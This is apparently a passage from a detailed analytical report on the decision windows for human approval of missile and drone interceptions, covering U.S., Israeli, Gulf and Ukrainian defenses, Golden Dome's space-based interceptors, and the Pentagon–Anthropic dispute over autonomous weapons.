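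*Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) explains that the president has delegated the authority to approve a shot at an incoming missile. That authority now sits with Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending North America. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues write that the decision has to come within minutes of a launch. Thomas Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS, likewise calls it "a game of minutes" in Fox 32 Chicago's *What would happen if North Korea fires a missile at the US*.

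The 15 minutes in the table allow for only one volley. This window is based on the interceptor flying for 12 minutes and hitting the warhead at least five minutes before impact. The crew would have to fire much sooner to leave time for a second volley and two minutes to check the result of the first. If the first interceptor needs eight minutes to reach an earlier meeting point, the window shrinks to five minutes. It would be shorter still for missiles aimed at places closer to North Korea.

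The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* reports that in December 2023 a Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) interceptor flew for the first time without igniting its third stage. Leaving that stage unlit allows the interceptor to release the part that hits the warhead sooner, so GMD can intercept missiles at closer range and a crew might be able to fire later.

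For now, a second volley is mostly theoretical. The American Physical Society calls shoot-look-shoot an untested aspiration for GMD and expects GMD to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be the warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors are enough for eight to eleven objects. The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each shot had an independent 55 percent chance of hitting, a warhead would have a 4 percent chance of surviving four shots and a 2 percent chance of surviving five. But the shots aren't independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor could easily fool the rest.

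### Whether time forces Patriot's automatic mode

In GMD, people decide whether to fire, although computers do most of the work of picking the warhead out of debris and decoys in space. That task is at least as complex as anything Patriot does, so GMD makes it harder to accept, as a general rule, Hawley's view that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to take a direct part.

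His point about time holds better for Patriot, but it depends on the size of the attack. Fifteen seconds is about as long as the Iron Dome officer near Eilat needed to question a technician and order an intercept. An alert Patriot operator could probably approve a shot at one missile in that time if the computer had already worked out where to send the interceptor. If ten missiles arrive together, those 15 seconds allow a second and a half for each. If a cue extends the window to 72 seconds, the operator has about seven seconds per missile, which is enough to approve each shot but hardly enough to check anything first.

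Automatic firing at short-range missiles is therefore due partly to their short flight times and partly to the size of the raid. A Patriot battery may face a dozen missiles at once. GMD's crews expect only a handful, and they have good reason to be careful because they have so few interceptors, each costing about $70 million.

Ballistic tracks are easy to identify, which strengthens the case for automatic firing. But the computer can still make mistakes. In 2003, a Patriot system misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

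### Anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea

In late 2023, the Houthis became the first force to use ballistic missiles against ships in combat. On December 26, the destroyer USS *Laboon* and Navy fighters shot down three ballistic missiles, 12 drones and two cruise missiles in a ten-hour period. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) reports how Jeremy Robertson, commander of the destroyer USS *Carney*, described these engagements. His crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could reach it, and then make sure that nobody was on deck where a launch could hurt them. "From start to finish," he said, it took between nine and 20 seconds.

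A missile fired from 150 kilometers away is in the air for nearly three minutes, so Robertson's figure covers only a small part of the flight, but it is still some of the best evidence of how fast a practiced crew can work. The *Carney* engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during its deployment, and its crew knew that more attacks could come on any day. Robertson stressed that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, which suggests that they often acted without waiting for him. He also credited the ship's systems, and his account fits either operator-approved firing or automatic firing with a veto. Radar can't check for people on deck, which was a reason to keep a person involved even when the target was obvious.

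Fear of blame can also slow a decision. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in the region, said in CSIS's *Preserving the Free Flow of Commerce in the Red Sea and Beyond* (2024) that he would never question a captain for firing at a missile coming down from 100,000 feet at several times the speed of sound. The officers on the *Stark* had more reason than a captain in that position to fear blame for a mistaken shot.

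### Iran's attacks, 2024 to 2026

Iran attacked Israel directly twice in 2024. Collins, the director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate that no previous ballistic missile attacks had been so dense or complex. In the second attack, in October, Iran left out drones and cruise missiles and fired only ballistic missiles. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) concludes that this gave Israel less time for its final preparations, though intelligence had probably warned of an attack. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour takes more than eight hours to cover 1,500 kilometers, while a subsonic cruise missile takes about an hour and a half and a ballistic missile takes ten minutes. Iran also coordinated the launches so that Israeli crews couldn't reload between them.

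In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran again put dozens of missiles in the air at once. It also fired 14 at Al Udeid, a U.S. air base in Qatar that Patriot batteries were defending, and one of them hit a communications facility.

The largest campaign began on February 28, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran had fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel by April 8, half of them with cluster warheads, according to Israeli military figures in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* (2026). Savelsberg cites an intercept rate of almost 90 percent. Warning saved lives even where interception failed. Of the 24 deaths he counts, only two were inside bomb shelters.

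Cluster warheads normally open one or two kilometers up, but Iran's opened much higher and spread bombs over areas seven or eight miles long. Once a warhead opened, the defense faced dozens of small targets instead of one. An intercept therefore has to happen earlier to be useful, as in the Patriot example.

The Gulf states are closer to Iran and had even less time. A missile with a range of 250 kilometers is in the air for less than four minutes. On the first day, the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles and reported intercepting all but five, which fell in the sea, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). Crews may have missed those five or deliberately let them go. By March 30, Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles at Gulf countries, which had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure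 on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Some of those interceptors were fired at drones.

Crowded skies increased the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. The Jerusalem Post reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three U.S. F-15E fighters on March 1, during heavy Iranian fire.

Iran also tried to cut the defense's warning time by hitting a large early-warning radar in Qatar and at least one THAAD-type radar in Jordan. In the Patriot example, a crew that loses its cue has 15 seconds instead of 72. Savelsberg thinks losing a single radar may not be critical in a network but could matter a great deal in a raid as large as those of 2024 and 2025. Iran fired fewer missiles at once after the first two days of the 2026 war, so it is unknown how the weakened network would have coped with larger salvos.

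### What the tests cover

Official tests involve far smaller attacks. DOT&E's review of fiscal year 2025 finds that GMD has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Regional systems such as Aegis and THAAD have shown they can handle a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles and realistic raids of short-range ones. The office says neither flight tests nor simulations have yet covered all the raids Aegis and THAAD might face. It credits Patriot with "some capability" against a raid, based on the defense of Al Udeid, but has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

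The previous year's DOT&E review describes an October 2023 Aegis test against two short-range ballistic missiles and two cruise missile targets at the same time. It was the Navy's first Aegis test to combine ballistic and cruise missile raids.

Some of the missing evidence has come from combat. Aviation Week (2024) reports that a team from the Navy, the Missile Defense Agency and industry studied the engagements in the Red Sea and the April 2024 defense of Israel, and sent software fixes to ships within two weeks to three months.

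This is little evidence of how quickly a surprised crew would decide, because a crew that knows when the target will appear can prepare in advance. The American Physical Society argues that realistic GMD tests would need unannounced launch times, and notes that GMD has never been tested against several missiles at once.

### Choosing which missiles to let through

Interceptors have become so scarce that crews can't fire at everything. An analyst quoted by RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, says defenders need at least two for each ballistic missile, in case one fails. The United States fired about 150 THAAD interceptors during the 12-day war in June 2025, and manufacturers make only 96 a year. After that war, *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, from CSIS, already raised concerns about the THAAD stock.

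The fighting of 2026 used up far more. CSIS's *Last Rounds* estimates that rebuilding U.S. stocks of seven important munitions will take one to four years. The ceasefire then broke down, and Dunlop (2026), in *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns*, describes frequent Iranian attacks by the end of July. Estimates of what is left vary:

- Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, puts the U.S. stock at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD.
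- ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives the loss in its title.
- Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the war used half of the Patriot interceptors and nearly 80 percent of THAAD's.

Park warns that the shortage may force commanders to take more risks over which missiles to intercept. Commanders could also take more risk by firing fewer interceptors at each missile. Suppose a defense has 250 interceptors, each with an independent 70 percent chance of a hit, and expects 250 missiles over the coming weeks. If it fires two at each missile, it runs out after 125 missiles and stops about 114. If it fires one at each, it can engage all 250 and stops about 175, but it lets through about 38 of the first 125 instead of 11. Commanders can use the hours or days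 between attacks to decide how many to fire at each missile, and a computer can then apply their decision in seconds.

A shortage of interceptors also favors shoot-look-shoot, which requires defenders to fire the first shot earlier and so leaves less time for human approval, even when the incoming missiles arrive no faster. Cheaper weapons can conserve interceptors where they are effective. Robertson said the *Carney* fired its five-inch gun at some of the more predictable targets to save missiles.

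A crew can also hold its fire at missiles that will land in the desert or the sea, as Iron Dome does with rockets. Savelsberg thinks Israel may have been rationing Arrow-3 in particular. Holding fire depends on predicting where the warhead will fall, and many Iranian missiles can now steer late in flight. In the medium-range example, the warhead is back in the atmosphere, where its fins can steer it, about 45 seconds before impact. The last useful order for THAAD came six seconds earlier, so if a warhead that seemed headed for empty desert turns toward an air base, only the lowest layer of the defense can still fire at it.

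## Hypersonic weapons and interceptors in space

Hypersonic weapons fly faster than Mach 5, as most ballistic missiles do, but they can steer for most of their flight and fly low enough that a ground radar detects them late. Some ballistic warheads can also steer, but only in the last seconds of flight. The two main kinds of hypersonic weapon are glide vehicles and hypersonic cruise missiles. A glide vehicle is launched on a large rocket, much like a ballistic warhead, and then glides without power through the upper atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that keeps it at speed.

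*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates a glider based on an experimental U.S. vehicle and compares it with a ballistic missile on the same rocket. The glider begins its glide 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometers from the launch point and 49 kilometers up, at 6.1 kilometers a second. A glider that starts at 6 kilometers a second loses half its speed to drag over 6,000 kilometers.

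Extending their figures with the standard equations for a steady glide gives a flight time of about 27 minutes over 8,100 kilometers, an average of 5 kilometers a second. A ballistic missile on the usual high arc takes about half an hour. On a flatter path it arrives before the glider, because it takes a short route and still spends most of the flight above the atmosphere. A country attacked from another continent therefore has about as much time as it would against older missiles, if it can track the glider from the start.

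### Ground radar alone, and with satellites

Tracy and Wright estimate that a ground radar can detect a glider from no more than a few hundred kilometers away. Suppose the glider in the example is still flying at 4 kilometers a second when the radar detects it, and the crew must hit it at least 30 kilometers away. The interceptor averages 1 kilometer a second, and tracking and launch take 13 seconds, as in the cruise missile example.

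| What the defense can use | Decision window |
|---|---|
| Ground radar that detects the glider at 300 km | 25 seconds |
| Ground radar that detects the glider at 500 km | 75 seconds |
| Satellites that track it from the start of the glide | About 15 minutes |

Satellites can detect the glider because air friction heats it to well over 1,000 degrees, making it glow in the infrared. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older U.S. early-warning satellites could detect it until it slowed to 3.5 kilometers a second, and the newer ones until it slowed to 1.6. The glider in the example never gets that slow before its final dive. A system like the newer satellites could also fix its position to within 300 meters. That isn't precise enough to hit it, so a radar or the interceptor's own sensor has to locate it more precisely, but people can use the earlier minutes to decide.

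Defenders may not know which target a hypersonic glider is heading for. At the start of the glide, the possible targets cover an area thousands of kilometers long. Each turn reduces the glider's speed and range, so the area shrinks as it flies. Once the glider is too slow for the newer satellites to detect, it can travel at most another 400 kilometers forward or 200 to the side, which leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

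Several batteries might therefore have to get ready for one glider. But a crew can decide whether to fire without knowing the glider's target. A commander can authorize every battery along the way to fire if the glider comes within reach. There is little reason to withhold that permission until the last moment, because a glider moving at 4 kilometers a second is too fast to be mistaken for an airliner.

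Wright and Tracy conclude in a later article that a glider can evade the best current defenses inside the atmosphere if it stays well above Mach 5 throughout its glide. In that case, the crew could have 15 minutes to approve a shot and the interceptor would still miss.

### Kinzhal and Zircon over Kyiv

Russia has used two types of missile that it calls hypersonic against Kyiv. The Kinzhal is a maneuverable, air-launched ballistic missile, and the Zircon is a cruise missile. A Ukrainian Patriot crew shot down a Kinzhal on May 4, 2023, which the Pentagon confirmed several days later. Ukraine reported shooting down six more on May 16, a figure that Russia disputed. On March 25, 2024, Ukrainian officials reported downing two Zircons fired from Crimea.

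Crimea is 600 to 700 kilometers from Kyiv. At Mach 5 to Mach 8, a missile covers that distance in four to eight minutes, about as long as a short-range ballistic missile would take. A hypersonic missile at an altitude of 30 kilometers would be above a ground radar's horizon from more than 700 kilometers away, so the detection range depends more on the power of the battery's radar than on the curve of the Earth.

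Although the Kinzhal is called hypersonic, if it arrives at about 2 kilometers a second, the speed of the ballistic missile in the earlier Patriot example, the crew has the same 15 seconds to decide. That rises to 72 seconds if another sensor has directed the radar toward the missile. The intercepts over Kyiv could have resulted from either quick human approval or automatic firing, so they are better evidence of what Patriot can hit than of how much its crews decided.

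### Hitting a rocket while it burns

A defense that tries to destroy a long-range missile during its boost phase, while the engines are still burning, has far less time to act. The missile is an attractive target then because it is bright and hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. Gliders go up on the same kind of rocket, so a boost-phase defense would in principle stop them too.

The American Physical Society worked out the timing for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fueled Hwasong-18. All times are in seconds after launch.

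| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
| Computers know its path well enough to fire | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful intercept, if Alaska needs protection | 260 | 145 |
| Last useful intercept for most of the other states | 285 | 165 |
| Engines burn out | 289 | About 170 |

Detection takes that long because the rocket may first have to climb above the clouds. The interceptor has to hit the missile before burnout because a missile that has nearly reached full speed can already send its warhead as far as the United States.

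For the Hwasong-18, that leaves 100 to 120 seconds between the first possible shot and the last useful hit. The interceptor needs all of that time to reach the missile, so the American Physical Society's basic estimates include no decision time. The society defines decision time as any extra time, after computers have first estimated the object's path, for people to check whether it is an intercontinental missile, another kind of rocket or a spoof. A 2012 study by the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor before those 65 and 45 seconds were up.

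Interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea would have the same problem. Against a Hwasong-18, waiting 30 seconds to fire shortens the reach of the faster of the two interceptors studied by about 135 kilometers, which leaves nowhere safe to station it. A Hwasong-15 flying toward Los Angeles would leave some time for a decision, but North Korea would be unlikely to choose the route that suits the defense.

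### The price of thirty seconds

Putting the interceptors in orbit avoids the problem of where to station them. But in low orbit they circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of reach of a launch site in North Korea. The defense needs enough of them that one is always within reach.

Giving people longer to decide costs more money, because each interceptor then has less time to fly and covers a smaller area, so more of them are needed. The area covered grows with the square of an interceptor's reach, so halving the reach roughly quadruples the number needed. The first two rows below are the American Physical Society's minimum estimates for stopping a single missile. The other two are rough extensions of those estimates for the same interceptor, which accelerates at 10 g to 4 kilometers a second.

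| Time allowed for a decision | Interceptors for one Hwasong-15 | Interceptors for one Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 60 seconds | About 800 | About 10,000 |
| 90 seconds | About 1,300 | More than 100,000 |

Against ten Hwasong-18s launched together, the first two figures rise to 16,000 and 36,000. So physics doesn't quite rule out a human decision. Allowing half a minute for one requires another hundred interceptors against a slow-burning missile, which a government might well pay for, but it more than doubles the fleet needed against a fast-burning one.

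In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) estimate how the cost of space-based interceptors changes with the time between a missile's launch and the interceptor's departure, which includes detection as well as any decision. Increasing that time from 15 to 45 seconds raises the initial cost of a fleet able to engage all 110 missiles in China's densest silo field from $99 billion to $142 billion. For Russia's Sarmat, which burns longer and releases its warheads over about another 100 seconds, the cost rises only from $10.4 billion to $12.5 billion. These estimates are low because they assume interceptors at $1.3 million each, a price described in the paper as unlikely, and one interceptor per missile with no spare for a miss. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing every year.

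An attacker can shorten the time available for interception by building missiles that burn out sooner. If a solid-fueled missile burned for only 100 seconds, 55 seconds would remain between the earliest firing solution and burnout, even if no time were spent on a human decision.

The 15-second case would require better sensors and a highly automated command system, and Lair and colleagues say it would leave "functionally no decision time". They warn that such a system could attack a peaceful space launch or a sounding rocket carrying scientific instruments. The American Physical Society says interceptors fired at a North Korean missile would often have to meet it over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. Interceptors launched on a false alarm could therefore look to either country like an attack.

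### What the United States plans to build

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The program, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit that can strike missiles in the boost phase.

It is still unclear whether the Pentagon will build Golden Dome's space-based interceptors. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026) reports that Space Force General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told Congress in April 2026 that they would not go into production unless they were affordable and could be built in large numbers. The next month, CBO estimated that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, which would account for 60 percent of the program's total cost over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's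 *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Lair and colleagues infer that CBO assumed a release time of around 15 seconds. If they are right, even a system of that size would leave no time for a person to decide.

Work on prototypes continues. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, according to MeriTalk. Jamison (2026) reports in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* that flight tests are planned for 2027. Golden Dome's first large tests covered software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

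Guetlein wants operators to choose how much automation they use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily. He expects them to move toward full automation as a fight speeds up. Operators have this choice in the layers that intercept warheads in space or near the ground. In the boost phase, it depends largely on how many interceptors the government has bought. If it has bought only enough for immediate firing, often no interceptor will still be able to reach the missile by the time an operator approves the shot.

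People could still decide when to arm the fleet, leaving it off in peacetime and turning it on in a crisis, much as an Aegis captain turns a key. They could also exclude launches that other countries have announced. That would guard against shooting down a satellite launch, but a fleet that is switched off can't stop a surprise attack. Protection against surprise is one of the program's aims. Its first phase is meant to deter a strike on the country's leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026). A system that has to reach those leaders for permission to fire would be a poor defense against a strike on them.

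Staffing and cost are also motives for automation, along with lack of time. A Defense Department official quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said that more autonomy would "help us reduce our manning" and the cost of keeping the system going. She expected AI to sort large amounts of data and present options to decision-makers, which assumes that a person still chooses.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the 90 seconds

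Missile defense became part of a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, used a hypothetical missile attack to argue the Pentagon's case, and the two sides disagree about how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered.

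Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dating it to early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false", and its spokesman said "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have let its models support missile defense.

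A Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, gives a different version. In it, the missile is intercontinental, the meeting took place in January, and a defense official describes the answer as an offer to work it out over the phone. Anthropic denied that too.

Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) in March that he had asked Anthropic's team about a barrage of hypersonic missiles with "90 seconds to act", which a machine could stop and a human couldn't. He said the team conceded that this might be an exception but told him to "just call me every time something happens", and that 20 people in the room could confirm this. In a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company had answered more plainly, "OK, we'll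 give you an exception for that."

Without a transcript, outsiders can't determine who said what on the phone call, but the two accounts overlap on missile defense. Michael says Anthropic was prepared to make an exception for it, and Anthropic says its draft terms already covered it. Michael's broader complaint was that he couldn't foresee every exception the military might need over the next 20 years. That argument is about who should decide on unforeseen uses, and it doesn't depend on how quickly missiles arrive. Anthropic's main argument was also a general one, that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

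The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut the company off from defense work, and Anthropic said it would sue.

The 90-second figure applies to a hypersonic glider only if the defense has lost or ignored most of its warning. A Chinese glider aimed at the United States would fly for around half an hour, and U.S. satellites would detect the launch. In the earlier example, a crew gets 90 seconds only if it has no satellite data and its radar first detects the glider about 560 kilometers away.

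Michael also told Pirate Wires that he had Golden Dome's orbital weapons in mind, and the number is more reasonable for them. Against a fast-burning missile, the period from the first possible shot to the last useful hit is 100 to 120 seconds. The interceptor needs that time to fly, so if a person spent 90 seconds deciding, the defense would need a fleet of more than 100,000 interceptors. His conclusion that this layer needs automatic firing is therefore sound, and his example understates the need for it.

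He argued less convincingly on the podcast that an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space" and would only be aimed at an attacking weapon. Airliners don't fly in space, but a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts might be there, and in the first minute after launch it can be hard to tell from a missile.

### Whether a language model has a place in the loop

Golden Dome will use AI in some form. Guetlein has said that AI is needed to combine the sensor data, choose a weapon for each threat and check the result. Most of this doesn't need a language model like Claude, which people mainly use to work with text, images and computer code. In a boost-phase engagement, the data are infrared readings of a bright moving point, and the output is a predicted path and an order to an interceptor. Specialized software can do that in a small fraction of a second, and engineers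 can test it against millions of simulated launches. The American Physical Society expects that machine learning might speed up the estimate of a missile's path, though nobody has measured by how much.

A language model might be able to answer within a few seconds, but by the square rule, even a five-second delay adds more than a tenth to the fleet needed against a Hwasong-18. The model would have to improve the decision enough to justify the larger fleet, which seems unlikely when it would have little information besides the infrared track.

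Michael's examples of what AI might do were telling a decoy from a warhead and picking a weapon to suit the trajectory. Most decoys appear after the engines burn out, when the warhead is coasting through space and the crews of Ground-based Midcourse Defense have about 15 minutes to decide. Specialized software would still be the natural choice for sorting the objects, but a language model could help with tasks that leave a person time to check its output. For instance, it could check a launch against announced space flights or summarize conflicting reports for the officer who has to approve the shot. It could also help engineers write and test the automatic rules months before any attack.

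## Ukraine's defense against mass raids of drones and cruise missiles

The weapon Russia sends most often against Ukrainian cities is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. It typically carries a warhead of 50 to 90 kilograms and is driven by a propeller at about 185 kilometers an hour, slow enough that a crew has plenty of time to approve a shot at a single drone. But Russia launches hundreds in a night, along with decoys, jet-powered drones, and cruise and ballistic missiles, so the defense can run short of crews, ammunition or coverage even when it has enough time to approve each shot.

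### The raid of November 19–20, 2026

One of the largest raids of the war began at 18:00 on November 19, 2026. According to Channel 24's *Russia Launched Over 400 Drones and About 80 Missiles at Ukraine* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the air force's statement, Russia launched drones from four places in Russia and from occupied Donetsk and Crimea. It fired cruise missiles from the Vologda region, north of Moscow, and from the Black Sea, and ballistic missiles from three regions near the border.

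Fenbert's *3 Kyiv bridges struck in massive Russian aerial assault on Ukraine* (2026) gives the times of the explosions in Kyiv. BlackSeaNews and UNN's *About 50 Missiles at Once Over Ukraine* (2026) add events farther west and the air force's warnings.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The attack begins. |
| 1:25 | Explosions start in Kyiv, minutes after a warning of ballistic missiles. |
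| Just before 2:00 | More ballistic missiles head for Kyiv. |
| 3:00–6:30 | Further rounds of explosions hit Kyiv. |
| 4:30 | A group of jet-powered drones flies toward Lviv, in the far west. |
| 6:22–6:45 | The air force repeatedly warns Kyiv of ballistic missiles from the north. |
| 6:50–6:55 | Cruise missiles approach Lviv from the east, and explosions follow. |
| 7:09 | The attack is still going on. |
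| 10:30 | The air force counts what it has stopped so far. |

The air force didn't say how many ballistic missiles Russia had fired (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*). President Zelensky put the number at 27, and the air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, repeated it that afternoon. The figure apparently includes Zircon missiles.

| Weapon | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped |
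|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 123 | 102 | 83% |
| Other drones, including decoys | 281 | 278 | 99% |
| Cruise missiles | 84 | 79 | 94% |
| Ballistic missiles | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Total | 515 | 462 | 90% |

Ballistic missiles made up a twentieth of the raid but nearly half of the 53 weapons that got through. Twenty-one of the 24 drones that got through had jet engines.

These shares make the defense look somewhat better than it was. "Stopped" includes drones that jamming sent off course, and the air force didn't count decoys separately, so some of the 278 may have carried no warhead. But not everything that got through hit a target. The air force recorded hits at 23 locations, and Fenbert reports that two cruise missiles and a jet-powered drone came down in Poland.

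Over sixteen and a half hours, 515 weapons is an average of one every two minutes for the whole country, but the peaks were much heavier. BNS's *After Vladimir Putin's Threat* (2026) reports that unofficial monitors counted up to 30 missiles over Ukraine at once, while UNN's report gives about 50.

Most of the cruise missiles flew toward western Ukraine, while the ballistic missiles mainly targeted Kyiv and its surroundings, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia fires about 100 missiles at Ukraine* (2026). In *More Than 100 Missiles* (Syneokyi, 2026), Ihnat says the western air command stopped two-thirds of the cruise missiles, which would be a little over 50.

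### How much warning each weapon leaves

Suppose a sensor detects each weapon 100 kilometers from its target. Reported speeds for the jet-powered Shaheds vary by model, so the table uses a slower and a faster one. The last column gives the longest time a weapon stays within a machine gun's reach, assuming the gun reaches one kilometer and the weapon flies straight over it.

| Weapon | Assumed speed | Time to cover 100 km | Time within reach of the gun |
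|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed | 185 km/h | 32 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Slower jet-powered Shahed | 350 km/h | 17 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Faster jet-powered Shahed | 500 km/h | 12 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Cruise missile | 864 km/h | 7 minutes | 8 seconds |

The total warning time can be much longer. Kyiv is about 470 kilometers in a straight line from Oryol, one of the launch sites. A propeller-driven Shahed covers that distance in two and a half hours and the faster jet-powered version in 56 minutes, but drones often take detours that lengthen the flight. A ballistic missile fired from the Bryansk region reaches Kyiv in four or five minutes, which is consistent with the short gap between the warning and the first explosions.

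The decision window for a single missile battery is shorter, because its own radar has to detect the drone. With the same radar, interceptor and delays as in the cruise missile example, the crew has more than 16 minutes to decide whether to fire at a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 100 meters, compared with 147 seconds for the cruise missile. A Shahed is small, so the radar might not detect it until it is 25 kilometers away, but even then the crew would have six minutes.

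### From first detection to a shot

Low-flying drones can pass between radars undetected, so Ukraine also listens for them with a network of microphones. In July 2024, General James Hecker, then the commander of U.S. air forces in Europe, publicly described the network as thousands of microphones on poles, costing about $500 each. A Shahed's engine is loud, and as the drone passes one microphone after another, a computer can calculate its course.

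Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometers. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed moves 750 meters and the faster jet version two kilometers, so the computer has to correct for the delay. The corrected position is accurate enough to send a gun team to the right road, but not to guide a missile.

Civilians who spot a drone or missile can also report it through a phone app called ePPO. They point the phone toward it and press a button, and the app sends the direction. Software combines these reports with the radar tracks and microphone data into one air picture, which crews can follow on tablets. This lets a gun team with no radar of its own prepare for a drone it can't yet see.

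Officers at the regional air commands then match targets with the units that can reach them. The usual choices are as follows:

- Mobile gun teams drive pickup trucks with heavy machine guns, searchlights and thermal sights. They are cheap, but only for drones that fly low and close by.
- Helicopter crews fly alongside a propeller-driven drone and shoot it with a machine gun. At 250 kilometers an hour, a helicopter needs nine minutes to catch a Shahed that is 10 kilometers ahead. It can't catch a jet-powered one from behind.
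- Jamming units block satellite navigation signals or imitate them, so the drones drift off course.
- Crews with interceptor drones fly small aircraft into the target.
- Fighters can cover a wide area and chase cruise missiles, as well as drones that get past the gun teams.
- Medium-range missile batteries protect cities and power plants, mainly against cruise missiles.
- Patriot batteries are among the few defenses Ukraine has against ballistic missiles, so commanders try to save their interceptors for those.

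People make decisions at several points in this sequence. An officer decides what a track is and who should deal with it. A controller clears fighters into an area or keeps them out. The leader of a gun team decides when to open fire, and a gunner pulls the trigger. Missile crews can also approve their shots, but the published results don't show which mode Patriot crews use.

Some of these decisions benefit from a delay. Debris from intercepted weapons fell at ten locations on November 20, and a team leader may prefer to let a drone pass a village before firing. A propeller-driven Shahed flies about 1.5 kilometers in 30 seconds. Waiting that long would use up most of the time the drone is within a machine gun's range, so a delay is more practical for a missile crew that has several minutes.

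Jamming is the main exception to human approval of each engagement. An officer decides when and where to switch it on, and it then affects every drone in range without individual approval. This is easier to accept than automatic gunfire because a pilot can usually cope with false navigation signals. But jamming can also disrupt Ukraine's own drones, and a drone that drifts off course may still crash into a house.

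### How interception rates changed

On August 26, 2024, Russia launched 127 missiles and 109 drones at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down 102 of the missiles (80 percent) and 99 of the drones (91 percent). The share of drones shot down was slightly lower than in the November 2026 raid, which had almost four times as many drones.

The rate didn't rise steadily in between. The Financial Times reported in the summer of 2025 that about 15 percent of drones were getting through between April and June, up from 5 percent in the previous three months. Russia was launching far more drones by then and flying many of them at two kilometers or higher. Flying higher gives the defense more warning, since a powerful enough radar on a 15-meter mast can detect a drone at an altitude of 2.5 kilometers from more than 200 kilometers away. But it also puts the drone out of reach of machine guns,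 the defense's cheapest weapon.

The jet-powered versions mattered most in the autumn of 2026. The air force's figures for the other raids in this table appear in h.ua's *Russia Launched a Massive Combined Strike on Ukraine on the Night of October 22* (2026) and h.ua's reports for November 26 and December 5.

| Raid in 2026 | Drones launched | Share with jets | All drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
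|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22 | 210 | 52% | 86% | 79% |
| November 20 | 404 | 30% | 94% | 83% |
| November 26 | 113 | 67% | 77% | 68% |
| December 5 | 123 | 85% | 75% | 70% |

In the first three of these raids, Ukraine stopped 97 percent of the drones without jets but only 78 percent of those with them. (The December 5 figures imply that it stopped 19 of 18 drones without jets, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.)

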